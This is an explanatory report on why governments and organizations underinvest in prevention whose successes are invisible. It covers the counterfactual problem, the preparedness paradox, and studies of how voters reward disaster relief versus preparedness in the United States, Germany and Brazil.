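# Political and organizational incentives against investing in invisible prevention

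## Why does successful prevention leave so little to see?

Prevention means acting before a harm occurs to make it less likely or less severe. Examples include flood defences, vaccination and much of the current work on the risks of artificial intelligence. Many people who study disasters or manage large organizations suspect that institutions do too little prevention because its successes give voters and executives nothing to see. Political scientists have found evidence for and against this view, and the question remains open. But the suspicion starts from a real difficulty about evidence, which is easiest to see in a small case.

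A town builds a levee. Years later the river rises, but the levee holds and the streets stay dry. The levee is prevention, as are the town's flood warnings and evacuation drills. All three also count as preparedness because the town paid for them before the flood to reduce its damage. If the water had come over the levee, the town would have needed relief, which is spending after a disaster to help victims and rebuild. Without the levee, the town would have flooded. That outcome is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the action, and nobody in the town ever observes it.

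The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) defines some of these terms differently. Its glossary entry *Prevention* covers measures to avoid disaster risks altogether and lists dams and embankments among its examples, so the levee counts as prevention there too. UNDRR's *Preparedness* (2017) is narrower than the usage above, covering contingency plans, stockpiles, evacuation arrangements and training, but no flood works. The best-known research on disaster spending and elections includes flood works in preparedness, and this report uses that wider sense from here on. It also uses "relief" more broadly than UNDRR's *Response* (2017), which treats "disaster relief" as another name for help with immediate and short-term needs and places recovery in a later stage, though it notes that the division between the two is not clear-cut.

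### Two readings of a quiet outcome

A town behind a levee may stay dry because the levee stopped a flood or because the river never rose above its natural bank. Residents can often tell which happened, because a gauge or a line of mud on the embankment shows how high the river rose. Many threats leave no such record. When a health agency traces and isolates the contacts of a few early patients, it cannot directly measure how many other people would otherwise have fallen ill.

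Theorists of causation have a stripped-down version of the puzzle, which *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) discusses under the name of bogus prevention. A bodyguard gives his employer an antidote in case an assassin has used poison. Let A be 1 if the assassin puts in the poison, B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and VS be 1 if the victim survives. Then

VS = max(1 − A, B),

which means that the victim dies only if there is poison and no antidote. Once the bodyguard has acted, B is 1 and the victim survives whatever the value of A. Survival therefore carries no information at all about whether there was poison.

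In the bogus case, the bodyguard gives an antidote to someone who was never poisoned. An earlier formal definition of causation counts the antidote as a cause of the survival, because in another possible situation, with poison and no antidote, the victim would have died. That seems wrong, and *Graded Causation and Defaults* corrects it by ranking situations according to how normal they are. Poisonings and antidotes are both unusual, so the situation in which the victim dies is neither more nor less normal than the real one, and the amended definition does not count the antidote as a cause. This is a problem for a bodyguard who wants a bonus. Whether he deserves credit depends on whether the assassin used poison, and nobody can infer that from the victim's survival, because with the antidote the victim survives either way.

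### An illustration in numbers

Prevention is seldom completely reliable, so a quiet outcome usually gives some evidence about whether the threat was real. Some invented figures show how much. Suppose an observer initially thinks a threat is 50% likely to be real. A real threat causes a disaster 80% of the time if nobody acts and 8% of the time if somebody takes preventive action. A false threat never causes one. If somebody acts and no disaster follows, the probability that the threat was real falls only slightly, from 50% to about 48%.

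It helps to picture 100 towns, half of them under a real threat.

| | 50 towns with a real threat | 50 towns with a false threat | Share of quiet towns where the threat was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No town acts | 40 disasters, 10 quiet | 50 quiet | 10 of 60, or 17% |
| Every town acts | 4 disasters, 46 quiet | 50 quiet | 46 of 96, or 48% |

An observer who knows that the towns acted should use the lower row. In the notation of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence,

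P(real | quiet) = (0.5 × 0.92) / (0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.46 / 0.96 ≈ 48%.

An observer who forgets about the prevention uses the upper row without noticing, and puts 0.2 where 0.92 belongs:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.10 / 0.60 ≈ 17%.

After the same quiet period, one observer has barely changed her mind and the other has more or less dismissed the warning. The gap widens with time. If each period is independent and carries the same chances, then after five quiet periods the first observer still puts the threat at about 40%, while the second puts it at roughly 1 in 3,000. Better prevention produces longer runs of quiet, which can discredit a sound warning almost completely.

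The careful observer ends up 48% confident that the threat is real, less than when she began. A quiet year is never evidence for the warning. At best, if prevention is perfect, it leaves her confidence unchanged, as in the antidote example. So an official who cites a calm year as proof that the measures worked is also making a mistake, though a smaller one. In this example only a disaster could prove the threat real, and prevention makes that proof scarce. Disasters would strike 40 of the 100 towns if nobody acted, but only 4 if everybody did.

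In the same table, spending on prevention raises the number of quiet towns from 60 to 96, so it protects 36 towns, but no one can tell which ones. A mayor who spends nothing still has a 60% chance of a quiet period, and if she gets one, she can point to the savings.

### When a warning works and then looks wrong

Hospitals can make the 17% observer's mistake when they evaluate software. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical model that forecasts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. A high score prompts clinicians to give fluids and hydrocortisone at once, and the patient's blood pressure holds. When the hospital later compares forecasts with outcomes, fewer high-risk patients have deteriorated than forecast, so the model appears to overestimate the risk. Models that lead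 to the most successful treatment may thus have the lowest measured accuracy, and clinicians may stop trusting them. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, had already warned that a model's users change the outcomes by which it is later judged. Balcarcel and colleagues explain convincingly how the error would arise, but they don't count how many good models hospitals have dropped because of it.

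Their paper also covers the opposite problem. Suppose a model gives certain transplant patients with severe lung failure less than a 10% chance of survival, and the hospital therefore withholds a demanding form of life support. The patients die, and the forecast looks accurate. When the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, the estimate falls further. Once people have acted on a forecast, a match with the outcome is no better a test of the forecast than a mismatch.

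Hospitals have many comparable cases, which governments mostly lack. A hospital system can randomly assign some units to use the model and others to go without it, then compare outcomes to estimate what would have happened without the model. Such trials are slow, expensive, and sometimes unethical. As an alternative, Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often clinicians follow the model's recommendations. If they nearly always do, the model's apparently poor accuracy may be a sign of success.

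A country in a pandemic has no control group to show what would have happened without its measures. *Successful containment of coronavirus means we will learn less about it* (Boudry, 2020) discusses an example from Britain. On 16 March 2020, the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team estimated in a report that an unchecked epidemic would kill half a million people in Britain, and that the milder measures the government then favoured would still leave about 250,000 dead. Within days the government moved to much stricter measures. Neil Ferguson, the report's lead author, then lowered his forecast of deaths, and sceptics took this as an admission of error. Ferguson replied that he had lowered it because of the new measures, and that his estimate for an epidemic without controls had not changed.

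Boudry, a philosopher of science, argues that critics of the lockdown had to weigh its costs against the deaths that would have occurred without it, not the actual toll. He also grants that a faulty assumption or a modelling error may have made Imperial's figures wrong. A low death toll could neither have vindicated nor refuted Ferguson, so anyone judging the forecast had to examine its assumptions or look at places where the epidemic had run further before anyone intervened. Northern Italy, about ten days ahead of other European countries, provided a rough comparison for a while. By Boudry's account, it did more to change minds in Europe than the epidemiologists' abstract arguments.

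### The preparedness paradox

In the preparedness paradox, people prepare successfully for a danger, then look back and wrongly conclude that it was small all along and the preparation was unnecessary. The warning that led them to prepare is a self-defeating prophecy, a prediction that leads people to prevent what it predicts.

The phrase "preparedness paradox" is older than this meaning. General Omar Bradley used it at a congressional hearing in July 1949 to mean that military readiness could bankrupt a country that could not safely do without it. Later writers gave it other meanings. In 2017, one consultancy applied it to aerospace and defence executives who felt well prepared for geopolitical changes beyond their control but less prepared for technological changes they could influence. The COVID-19 pandemic brought the phrase back into use in 2020, mostly in its present sense. Some people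 said "prevention paradox" instead, but the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had introduced that term for a different idea, that a measure of great benefit to a population may offer little to each person in it.

Pandemics are an especially bad case because everyday experience misleads people in the same direction as the statistics. *Mechanics of pandemics* explains why. If a disease often puts people in hospital and hospitals have few beds, controls must keep infections very low, since even a modest outbreak would fill the wards. At such low levels, most people are unlikely to know anyone who is ill. The more severe the disease, the lower infections must be kept, and the less of the disease people see while the controls work. People who judge the danger by whether their friends are ill will therefore find the restrictions most puzzling when the case for them is strongest.

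The computer repairs made before the year 2000 are the standard example of the paradox, and environmental policy supplies others. Countermeasures greatly reduced both the ozone hole and acid rain, but in 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh pointed out that nobody talked about them any more and suggested that neither had ever been worth the worry. A levee can even leave more people in the water's path if it fails, because after decades without a flood, residents may come to regard the land behind it as flood-free and build there.

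Anyone who calls a calm year an example of the preparedness paradox is claiming that the danger was real and that the preparation stopped it. The calm year alone cannot establish this, because someone who sold a useless precaution could cite it just as easily. Scientists could support the claim with measurements in the cases of ozone and acid rain.

### Four obstacles to investment

Invisible benefits are one reason an institution might spend too little on prevention. Three other causes are often present too, and it is easy to attribute their effects to invisibility.

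One problem is delay. A mayor pays for a levee this year, and the flood that justifies it may come thirty years later, when someone else holds the office. Long gaps between floods also let the memory of the last one fade. People tend to give more weight to a known cost now than to an uncertain gain later. Delay would be a problem even if everyone could see the benefit once it arrived.

The benefits of prevention can also be shared. A levee is a public good because it protects everyone behind it, including people who opposed it or paid nothing. A resident may prefer a cheque made out to her over a lower risk shared with ten thousand neighbours. Whether a benefit is shared is separate from whether it is visible. A street lamp is a public good that people can easily see, while a householder who waterproofs her cellar gets a private benefit that nobody sees.

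The remaining obstacle is that the harm from an accident, or the cost of preventing it, can fall on outsiders. A firm that skips a safety check keeps the saving, while its customers or neighbours may suffer most of the harm if an accident follows. UNDRR's examples of prevention include land-use rules that forbid any settlement in high-risk zones. Such rules protect people who might one day have lived there, but the land's present owners bear the cost and know exactly what they have lost.

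All four obstacles look the same in a budget, as low spending on prevention, but they lead to different predictions. If people neglect prevention because they cannot see what it does, showing them what it averted should change their minds. Information should help much less where the problem is a short term of office, or where a firm can leave others to bear the harm. Longer terms or legal liability would help more in those cases. If voters give less weight to benefits they share with their neighbours, they should support relief that repairs public roads as little as they support a levee, and favour only relief that reaches them personally.

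## Do voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness?

The best-known evidence that voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness comes from American presidential elections. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined the results of the five elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in about 3,100 counties. The president's party tended to gain votes at the next election where relief spending rose, but not where preparedness spending rose. The paper is part of the research on retrospective voting, in which people judge those in office by what happened or what they did during their term.

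Most of the relief in the data went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops to a storm. Preparedness spending covered flood control, beach protection, earthquake and hurricane planning, and firefighter training. From 1985 to 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion a year in property and crop damage, in 2008 prices. The federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

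The gap between relief and preparedness spending widened. In the three years before the 1988 election, the government spent $5.00 per head on relief and $1.41 on preparedness. Before the 2004 election, it spent $68.18 on relief and $0.53 on preparedness. The $0.53 excludes a large programme of grants to fire departments, mostly meant for terrorism preparedness. Including them would raise the figure to $3.55. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told Healy and Malhotra that relief had grown partly because, after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew, critics had complained mainly about the agency's failure to help victims.

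### Comparing each county with itself

A county on a hurricane coast receives more relief than a county in the mountains, and it may also lean towards one party for unrelated reasons. Healy and Malhotra therefore gave each county its own baseline (a county fixed effect) and each election its own national swing (a year fixed effect). What remains is the change within a county from one election to the next, beyond the change in the country as a whole. Their equation is, in words,

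vote share = county effect + year effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote share + error,

where the vote share is that of the president's party. Each spending measure is ln(x + 1), with x the dollars spent per head in the county over the three years before the election. The logarithm keeps a few counties with enormous sums from dominating the result, and the added 1 lets a county with no spending score zero.

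In the fuller of the two main models, the coefficient on relief is 0.454 (standard error 0.133) and the coefficient on preparedness is −0.136 (standard error 0.104). An estimate more than about two standard errors from zero is unlikely to be due to chance, so the relief result is strong, while the preparedness result can't be distinguished from no effect. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person would gain the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there.

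Healy and Malhotra also used the relief coefficient to estimate the cost of each additional vote. A 1% rise in relief over a four-year term costs about $122 million and adds about 0.0045 percentage points to the vote share. With 100 million people voting, that comes to 4,500 votes, or about $27,000 per vote. The regression counts only three years of spending per election, which would put the cost nearer $20,000.

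The main reason to doubt the estimated effect of relief on votes is that relief isn't distributed among counties at random. A county that had given the president's party one more percentage point of the vote at the previous election received 1.8% more relief. The model controls for the previous vote, but if a White House could tell where its support was already growing and sent money there, the estimate would include votes the party would have gained anyway. The relief result held up under several checks, including a matching method and controls for local income and for spending in neighbouring counties.

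### The $15 estimate

Voters would be right to ignore preparedness if it did nothing. To find out whether it did, Healy and Malhotra ran a second regression, this time with disaster damage as the outcome and preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles as the main cause. The coefficient they used is −0.105, which means that 1% more preparedness went with 0.105% less damage in the next cycle. The rest is multiplication:

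- Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so 0.105% of it is about $49.4 million.
- Preparedness over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1% of it is $6.7 million.
- $49.4 million / $6.7 million = $7.37 of damage avoided per dollar, in one election cycle.

A levee lasts longer than one cycle, so they added up the later benefits as well. They assumed that money could have earned 4% a year elsewhere, which compounds to 17% over four years, and that the works lose value at 6% a year, which compounds to 26%. The benefit therefore shrinks by a factor of 1.17 × 1.26 ≈ 1.47 with each successive term, and the sum of the whole series is

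$7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15.

The "fifteen to one" figure is the middle of a wide range. The standard error on the −0.105 coefficient is 0.042, and carrying the usual 95% interval through the same steps gives returns from about $3 to about $27. Preparedness pays for itself across that range. The steps also treat the coefficient as a pure percentage effect. Because of the added 1, a 1% rise in spending raises the preparedness measure by less than 1% where spending is low, so the true return may be somewhat smaller.

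Healy and Malhotra also cautioned that the $15 is an average over projects the government chose to fund, and that a sensible government funds the most urgent projects first, so the best unfunded project would return less. They still used the average to illustrate the stakes. One extra dollar of preparedness spending per person in the 2000 cycle, about $291 million, would have produced a net gain of roughly $4 billion if the new projects had returned as much as the old ones. They added that they did not know the best mix of relief and preparedness, and that their results gave no reason to cut relief.

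The average also combines different kinds of spending. Spending meant to improve the response to a disaster, such as training for emergency crews, showed no clear effect on damage when analyzed separately (−0.030, with a standard error of 0.075). The savings seem to come from the rest of the category, which includes flood works and hazard mitigation. The training could still be worthwhile, because the outcome measured was damage to property and crops, and rescue crews mainly save lives.

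### Why relief won votes

Healy and Malhotra listed five reasons why voters might reward relief but not preparedness. Three are the obstacles described earlier (low visibility, an unseen counterfactual and shared benefits). Voters also might not be able to tell which president paid for a ten-year project, or might care only about the last few months before an election.

Confusion over which president paid for a project does not seem to explain why voters don't reward preparedness. About 45% of preparedness spending went to projects that started and finished within one presidential term, and voters rewarded these no more than the others (−0.142, with a standard error of 0.124). Short memories did not explain the pattern either, since spending in the final year before the election had about the same effect as spending over three years, for both relief and preparedness.

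To test whether low visibility explains why voters don't reward preparedness, Healy and Malhotra checked whether voters rewarded it once the sums were large enough to notice. They found no such threshold. This is a weak test because a bigger levee is easier to see, but the flood it prevents is just as hard to see. They also had no measure of press coverage and did not directly test whether voters struggle to imagine what would have happened without the preparation.

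One term in their model comes close to such a test. It measures whether preparedness spending from the previous term won more votes in places that later suffered heavy damage, where residents might have seen the works in action. The coefficient is 0.015, with a standard error of 0.03, so there is no sign that it did. But in two of the four elections the model covers, 1996 and 2004, the White House had changed parties since the money was spent. In 1996, for example, a voter grateful for a levee built under the first President Bush had no reason to reward Bill Clinton for it.

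The most informative result came from splitting relief and preparedness spending into direct payments to individuals and collective spending, such as debris removal or flood works.

| Effect on vote share (standard error) | Paid to individuals | Shared by the area |
|---|---|---|
| Relief | 0.52 (0.13) | −0.05 (0.16) |
| Preparedness | −0.11 (0.52) | −0.10 (0.09) |

Only relief paid to individuals earned votes. Shared relief, such as debris removal, had no measurable effect on votes, though it has none of the disadvantages of prevention. Voters can see a crew clearing fallen trees from a road, the crew arrives soon after the storm, and everyone knows what the road was like before. This suggests that invisible benefits are not the only reason voters fail to reward prevention.

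Among shared benefits, relief did no better than preparedness. Relief's whole advantage in this study comes from payments to individuals. Comparing relief and preparedness payments to individuals, in the left-hand column, would isolate the effect of timing and visibility, but only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals. The standard error is therefore enormous, and the estimate is compatible with a reward as large as the one for relief cheques or with a heavy penalty. Healy and Malhotra wrote that voters appeared not to value preparedness under any circumstances, but they warned against relying on the estimate for individual preparedness payments. These elections can't show whether a household grant for storm shutters, for example, would be popular.

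Their own discussion includes cases in which voters supported shared protection. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, Californians approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control with 64% of the vote. The measure won 67% in Los Angeles County, although most of the money was for levees hundreds of miles away in the Central Valley. Public concern about flooding may not last, however. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there ranked flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, so the real drop was probably smaller than these figures suggest.

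Project Impact fits the main finding less well. In the late 1990s FEMA gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters together with local businesses and officials, which made the work unusually public. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the incumbent Democrats' vote share was 1.9 points more favourable in the counties with these communities than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive, because FEMA chose the communities and the comparison doesn't rule out other differences between those counties and the rest. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme was later credited with limiting the damage.

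### Was the preparedness budget too small to win votes?

The two main coefficients measure responses to percentage changes in spending. One per cent of annual relief spending was $30.5 million, compared with $1.95 million for preparedness. If voters had rewarded both kinds of spending with the same number of votes per dollar, the preparedness coefficient would have been about a sixteenth of the relief coefficient, or 0.03.

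Healy and Malhotra tested whether the coefficients on relief and preparedness spending were equal, and firmly rejected equality. But equal coefficients would have meant that a dollar of preparedness won about sixteen times as many votes as a dollar of relief. They did not compare votes per dollar, which a president would need to know to decide where to spend the next dollar.

By this report's own calculation from the study's published figures, the 95% interval around the preparedness coefficient runs from −0.34 to +0.07. The interval includes 0.03, the coefficient at which preparedness would earn as many votes per dollar as relief, so on this simple calculation the study does not rule out that possibility. It could hardly have detected an effect that small, because its standard error, 0.104, is more than three times as large.

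The simple reckoning ignores the added 1 in ln(x + 1), which matters a good deal when x is small. Under the full formula, an extra dollar per head changes the vote share by

β × [ln(x + 2) − ln(x + 1)],

so the result depends on how much the county was already receiving. The table gives two starting points. The second uses the average of the five election cycles, which is $30.46 per head for relief and $1.13 for preparedness without the fire department grants (the regressions leave those grants out too).

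| Gain in percentage points from an extra $1 per head | Relief | Preparedness | 95% interval for preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from no spending of either kind | +0.31 | −0.09 | −0.24 to +0.05 |
| Starting from the national averages | +0.014 | −0.05 | −0.13 to +0.03 |

Starting from the national averages, relief and preparedness spending could earn equal votes per dollar, and preparedness could even earn more. In a county that starts with no spending, the model rules out equality, because the first dollar of relief is worth 0.31 points, far above the top of the interval for preparedness.

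Most counties resemble the first row, since relief was $1 per head or less in about two-thirds of the observations. But most of the money went to places more like the second, because a few badly hit counties received very large sums. The first row also calls for caution, because its large figure for a county with no relief partly reflects the logarithm's assumption that the first dollar has far more effect than the hundredth. Measuring spending in cents instead of dollars before adding the 1 would change the curve.

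The study rules out a large reward. Healy and Malhotra calculated that if preparedness spending had the same coefficient as relief spending, an extra dollar per person in 2000 would have won 0.22 points. Their calculation leaves out the added 1. Including it gives 0.15, which is still several times more than the data allow. The results don't suggest a small reward either. The estimate is negative in every main version of the model, and it ranged from −0.189 to +0.007 when Healy and Malhotra dropped each election in turn. Preparedness spending therefore had no detectable electoral benefit at the levels presidents funded. It is much less certain that it won fewer votes per dollar than relief did.

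### A flood in Germany

The flood on the Elbe in August 2002 offers an unusually clear test of whether voters reward disaster relief. It struck about a month before a federal election that Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's Social Democrats (SPD) seemed likely to lose. The government sent some 45,000 soldiers, began emergency payments within days, and set up a relief fund of €7.1 billion. *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (Bechtel and Hainmueller 2011) compared the 29 electoral districts on the flooded rivers with the other 270.

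Difference-in-differences takes the change in the flooded districts and subtracts the change elsewhere. Between 1998 and 2002 the SPD lost about 3 points in the dry districts and gained about 4 in the flooded ones, so the estimated effect is about 7 points. This estimate is valid only if the SPD's support would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the flood. Between 1994 and 1998 it had, rising 4.6 points in each. Nearly all the flooded districts were in East Germany, where Schröder's opposition to war in Iraq might have been especially popular, which could also explain some of the gain. But monthly polls showed the SPD's support following much the same course in both areas until the flood.

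Bechtel and Hainmueller estimate that each vote cost a little over €60,000. About 2 of the 7 points remained in the 2005 election. By 2009 the estimated effect had fallen to 0.7–1.3 points, and it was no longer distinguishable from zero in the models with full controls.

The study doesn't measure preparedness, so it can't show that voters neglect it. It also can't separate the effect of the payments from the effects of soldiers working on the dykes or ministers visiting the flooded towns. Some voters remembered a benefit for three years, which is longer than a strict theory of short-sighted voters would allow. But Bechtel and Hainmueller regard this as close to the best case, because the payments were very large, came just before an election, and left no doubt about who had made them. If gratitude fades within seven years even under those conditions, a politician can't expect much for a levee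 that first proves useful after thirty.

### Rewards for asking

Politicians can win votes for disaster relief before any money arrives, and even when none does. A US governor asks the president to declare a disaster, and the president alone decides whether to issue the declaration, which allows federal aid. In *Make It Rain?*, Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied how storm damage, declarations and refusals in the six months before each election were related to county votes for governors from 1970 to 2006 and for presidents from 1972 to 2004, using county and year fixed effects.

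| Effect on the incumbent's vote share, in percentage points | Governor | President |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster declared in the county | +4.0 | +0.5 |
| President refuses the state's request | +2.7 | −0.9 |

When presidents refused governors' requests for federal disaster aid, the governors still gained votes and the presidents lost them. This complicates the idea that only private payments matter. Voters, or the newspapers and local politicians who influence them, also seem to respond to a visible attempt to help, although voters may have been rewarding an attempt to get them a payment. The governors' gains are also hard to reconcile with Healy and Malhotra, who found no significant reward for governors from federal relief. However, that study counted dollars over three years, while this one counted declarations close to an election.

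Gasper and Reeves found that governors and presidents lose votes when storms do more damage, though they did not measure preparedness. A levee that reduces the damage should therefore also reduce the loss of votes, even if no voter thinks about the levee. By their coefficients, halving the damage would save a governor only about 0.09 points and a president about 0.02, while a disaster declaration gains a governor about 4 points and a president about half a point. In their example, $20,000 of damage in a county of 10,000 voters lowers a president's vote share by a quarter of a point, so even preventing all of it would help him less than one declaration.

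They also infer, more cautiously, that governors and presidents may have reason to neglect mitigation, since a disaster declaration can usually make up for the support they lose after a storm. Researchers still disagree about whether voters punish incumbents for storm damage. Healy and Malhotra found no significant penalty, and *Disasters and Elections*, a historical study of damage and relief, describes the research on these effects as contradictory. If voters don't penalize damage, preventing it brings no indirect electoral reward.

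### Droughts in Brazil

Voters in north-east Brazil have a practical reason to care about relief. Fons-Rosen, Boffa and colleagues found that before mayoral elections, a district whose mayor belonged to the president's political camp was 18.1 percentage points more likely to receive drought aid, which nearly doubled its chances. The difference appeared only in districts of intermediate aridity.

Voters who expect the central government to favor its allies when it distributes relief may choose a well-connected mayor to secure the next delivery of aid. Cavalcanti (2018), in *Voters sometimes provide the wrong incentives*, found evidence of this. After a drought, local governing parties allied with the central government gained votes, and he argues that voters wanted to keep partisan relief flowing. Unlike the grateful voters Bechtel and Hainmueller describe, these voters are looking ahead.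 Each may be choosing sensibly given how the government distributes aid, but the result is a poor policy for everyone.

Interviews in the region in 2014 and 2016 point to a similar problem. *Distributive Politics in NE Brazil*, published by the Midwest Political Science Association, describes water trucks and crop insurance payments that politicians can direct to particular neighbourhoods and households. Some poor farmers "pray for drought", because relief makes their income steadier than it is in a normal year. Local elites sell the water and own the trucks. A mayor who maintained the reservoirs would have fewer favours to hand out, which is a different problem from having no visible results.

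Cavalcanti's study also covers preparedness, and it gives a more favourable picture of voters than the American evidence does. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, reports Cavalcanti's finding that after droughts, Brazilian voters rewarded the president's party for both relief and preparedness spending, although the reward for relief was larger and more robust to changes in the model. Hartmann also cites Gallego's work on Colombian mayors, which found significant electoral effects after disasters for private transfers but not for local public goods. This is consistent with the difference between cheques and shared relief in the American evidence.

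If voters could not see preparedness at all, it would be hard to explain why they rewarded it, even if they rewarded relief more. But vote totals cannot show why the reward for preparedness was weaker. Hartmann's experiment in Malawi suggests that people value effective protection about as highly as effective relief, but doubt that politicians will deliver the protection.

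## Do voters dislike prevention, overlook it or distrust it?

Healy and Malhotra found that preparedness spending won American presidents no measurable votes, but their county data could not show why, as they acknowledged on the website Good Authority. Voters might dislike prevention and prefer to spend the money on relief or something else. They might want prevention but overlook it because they never hear what officials have spent or what the spending achieved. Or they might know about the spending but distrust it, suspecting that the work will fail or that the politician behind it stands to gain.

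The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If voters dislike levees, a politician has to build them against voters' wishes. If voters merely overlook levees, the politician needs to publicize them, but publicity could make matters worse if voters distrust the spending.

### Do Americans want prevention?

The main evidence against the idea that voters dislike prevention comes from *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), for which Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. Their questions covered epidemics, floods and storms. The *Journal of Politics* printed the final version in April 2026.

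Gilens and colleagues explained the difference between prevention and relief to respondents and reminded them that much higher spending might require a tax increase. On a scale from 0 (much less spending) to 1 (much more), the average answer in 2021 was 0.72 for prevention and 0.68 for relief, so people wanted to spend more on both. But when asked which should have priority, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Strong majorities of Trump voters, Republicans and people with little trust in the federal government also put prevention first, although only about half of each group wanted to spend more on it.

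The pandemic probably explains some of this enthusiasm, but not most of it. Between 2021 and 2023, support for more prevention spending fell by 6.6 points and support for more relief spending by 3.0. The share putting prevention first fell by about 5 points but remained a clear majority. In a January 2006 poll, 70% of Americans considered disaster preparedness a very important national priority, compared with 78% for national defence, though Hurricane Katrina had struck only a few months earlier.

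People may also give the answer they think a researcher wants. To check for this, Gilens and colleagues asked an open question about disaster spending before mentioning prevention or relief. About 30% of respondents brought up prevention and 33% brought up relief. Those who brought up prevention were later more likely to support it, which suggests they had some view of their own before the survey began.

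Another part of the survey gives more reason for caution. Respondents read nine arguments for putting prevention first and ten for putting relief first, in random order, and after each set said whether they agreed with that priority. Those who read the case for prevention first averaged 0.80 on prioritizing prevention. After reading the case for relief, the same people averaged 0.55 on prioritizing relief. Both scores are above the neutral midpoint of 0.5, although the two priorities contradict each other. Perfectly consistent answers would add up to 1, not 1.35. Many people seem willing to agree with any sensible-sounding priority after reading arguments for it. Prevention still scored higher in every comparison, including 0.72 to 0.55 among people who had read both sets of arguments, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the level of support.

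Having a fixed budget makes it harder for survey respondents to support everything. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked a quota sample of 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Among those given no extra information, the median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino estimate that the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness from 1985 to 2010, which would put preparedness at roughly 3% of the total.

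Bechtel and Mannino stress that the median was significantly below half, and treat voters' reluctance as a possible cause of underinvestment. Gilens and colleagues cite the same 48% as a sign of mass support, which is the more natural reading when the figure is compared with what the government spends. But people with no firm opinion may well settle near the middle when asked to fill two bars. The answer is therefore good evidence that most people don't dislike preparedness, but much weaker evidence that they want half the disaster budget to go to it.

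### Would they vote for it?

People who want a policy may not vote for the politician who provides it, so Gilens and colleagues asked their respondents to imagine a state governor running for re-election. They told a random half to imagine that they had voted for the governor last time, and the other half that they had not. Each respondent then judged four versions of the governor's record. The governor had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for more spending, or had not increased spending in order to avoid those tax rises and cuts.

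| The governor's record | Average likelihood of voting for the governor (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Increased prevention spending | 0.57 |
| Did not increase prevention spending | 0.44 |
| Increased relief spending | 0.48 |
| Did not increase relief spending | 0.45 |

Raising prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. The share of people who said they would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points with more prevention spending and by 1.5 points with more relief spending. The result also held when Gilens and colleagues looked only at the first governor each person judged.

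The weak reward for relief in this experiment calls for caution, because relief has won substantial numbers of votes in real elections, both in the United States and along the Elbe after flooding. The imaginary governor's relief lacked much of what seems to make relief popular. It went to no particular people, whereas in Healy and Malhotra's data all the measurable gains came from payments to individuals. The respondent's own state also paid for it through taxes and cuts, while a flooded county that receives federal relief pays only a small share of the cost. The experiment may be a fair test of how people judge the two policies in principle, but it is a poor simulation of an election after a storm.

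Unlike most real voters, respondents also knew exactly what the governor had done. The questionnaire's section on the governor came after the nineteen arguments, one of which gave an expert estimate that a dollar spent on prevention saves fifteen dollars. Gilens and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where prevention and relief are equally easy to observe.

Their samples were also non-probability samples, meaning a survey firm recruited people to fill quotas instead of drawing them at random from the population. The researchers weighted the answers by education, income, age and party, but weighting cannot correct for other differences between people who take online surveys and people who don't. The researchers also dropped respondents who rushed or failed attention checks, which is good practice but leaves a group more attentive than the electorate.

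Many American states put spending measures to a referendum, so voters sometimes decide directly whether to fund prevention. Gilens and colleagues found 12 statewide measures on natural disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022, excluding broad infrastructure packages. State legislatures had placed 11 of these on the general election ballot, and voters approved nine of the 11, or 82%. By comparison, voters approved 75% of all measures that legislatures placed on general election ballots from 1990 to 2016. Texans voted by 78% to 22% to put about $800 million into flood works, and 59% of New Jersey voters approved $400 million in bonds for dams and flood control.

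There were only 11 measures, so one more defeat would have reduced the pass rate to 73%. A few also fit the category only loosely. A 2020 Louisiana amendment, for example, let the state use its savings to cover its costs in federally declared disasters, which sounds closer to relief than prevention. A narrower comparison with other money measures on the same state ballots gave pass rates of 71% for prevention and 65% for the others, but it included only seven prevention measures. These votes show that prevention is about as popular as other things legislatures ask voters to fund, but not that it is unusually popular.

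The researchers could compare a pre-election poll with the result for one measure, the California flood bond of 2006, and in that case support in the poll carried over to the vote. Among likely voters who had made up their minds, 59.6% said they would vote yes, and 64.3% of voters did.

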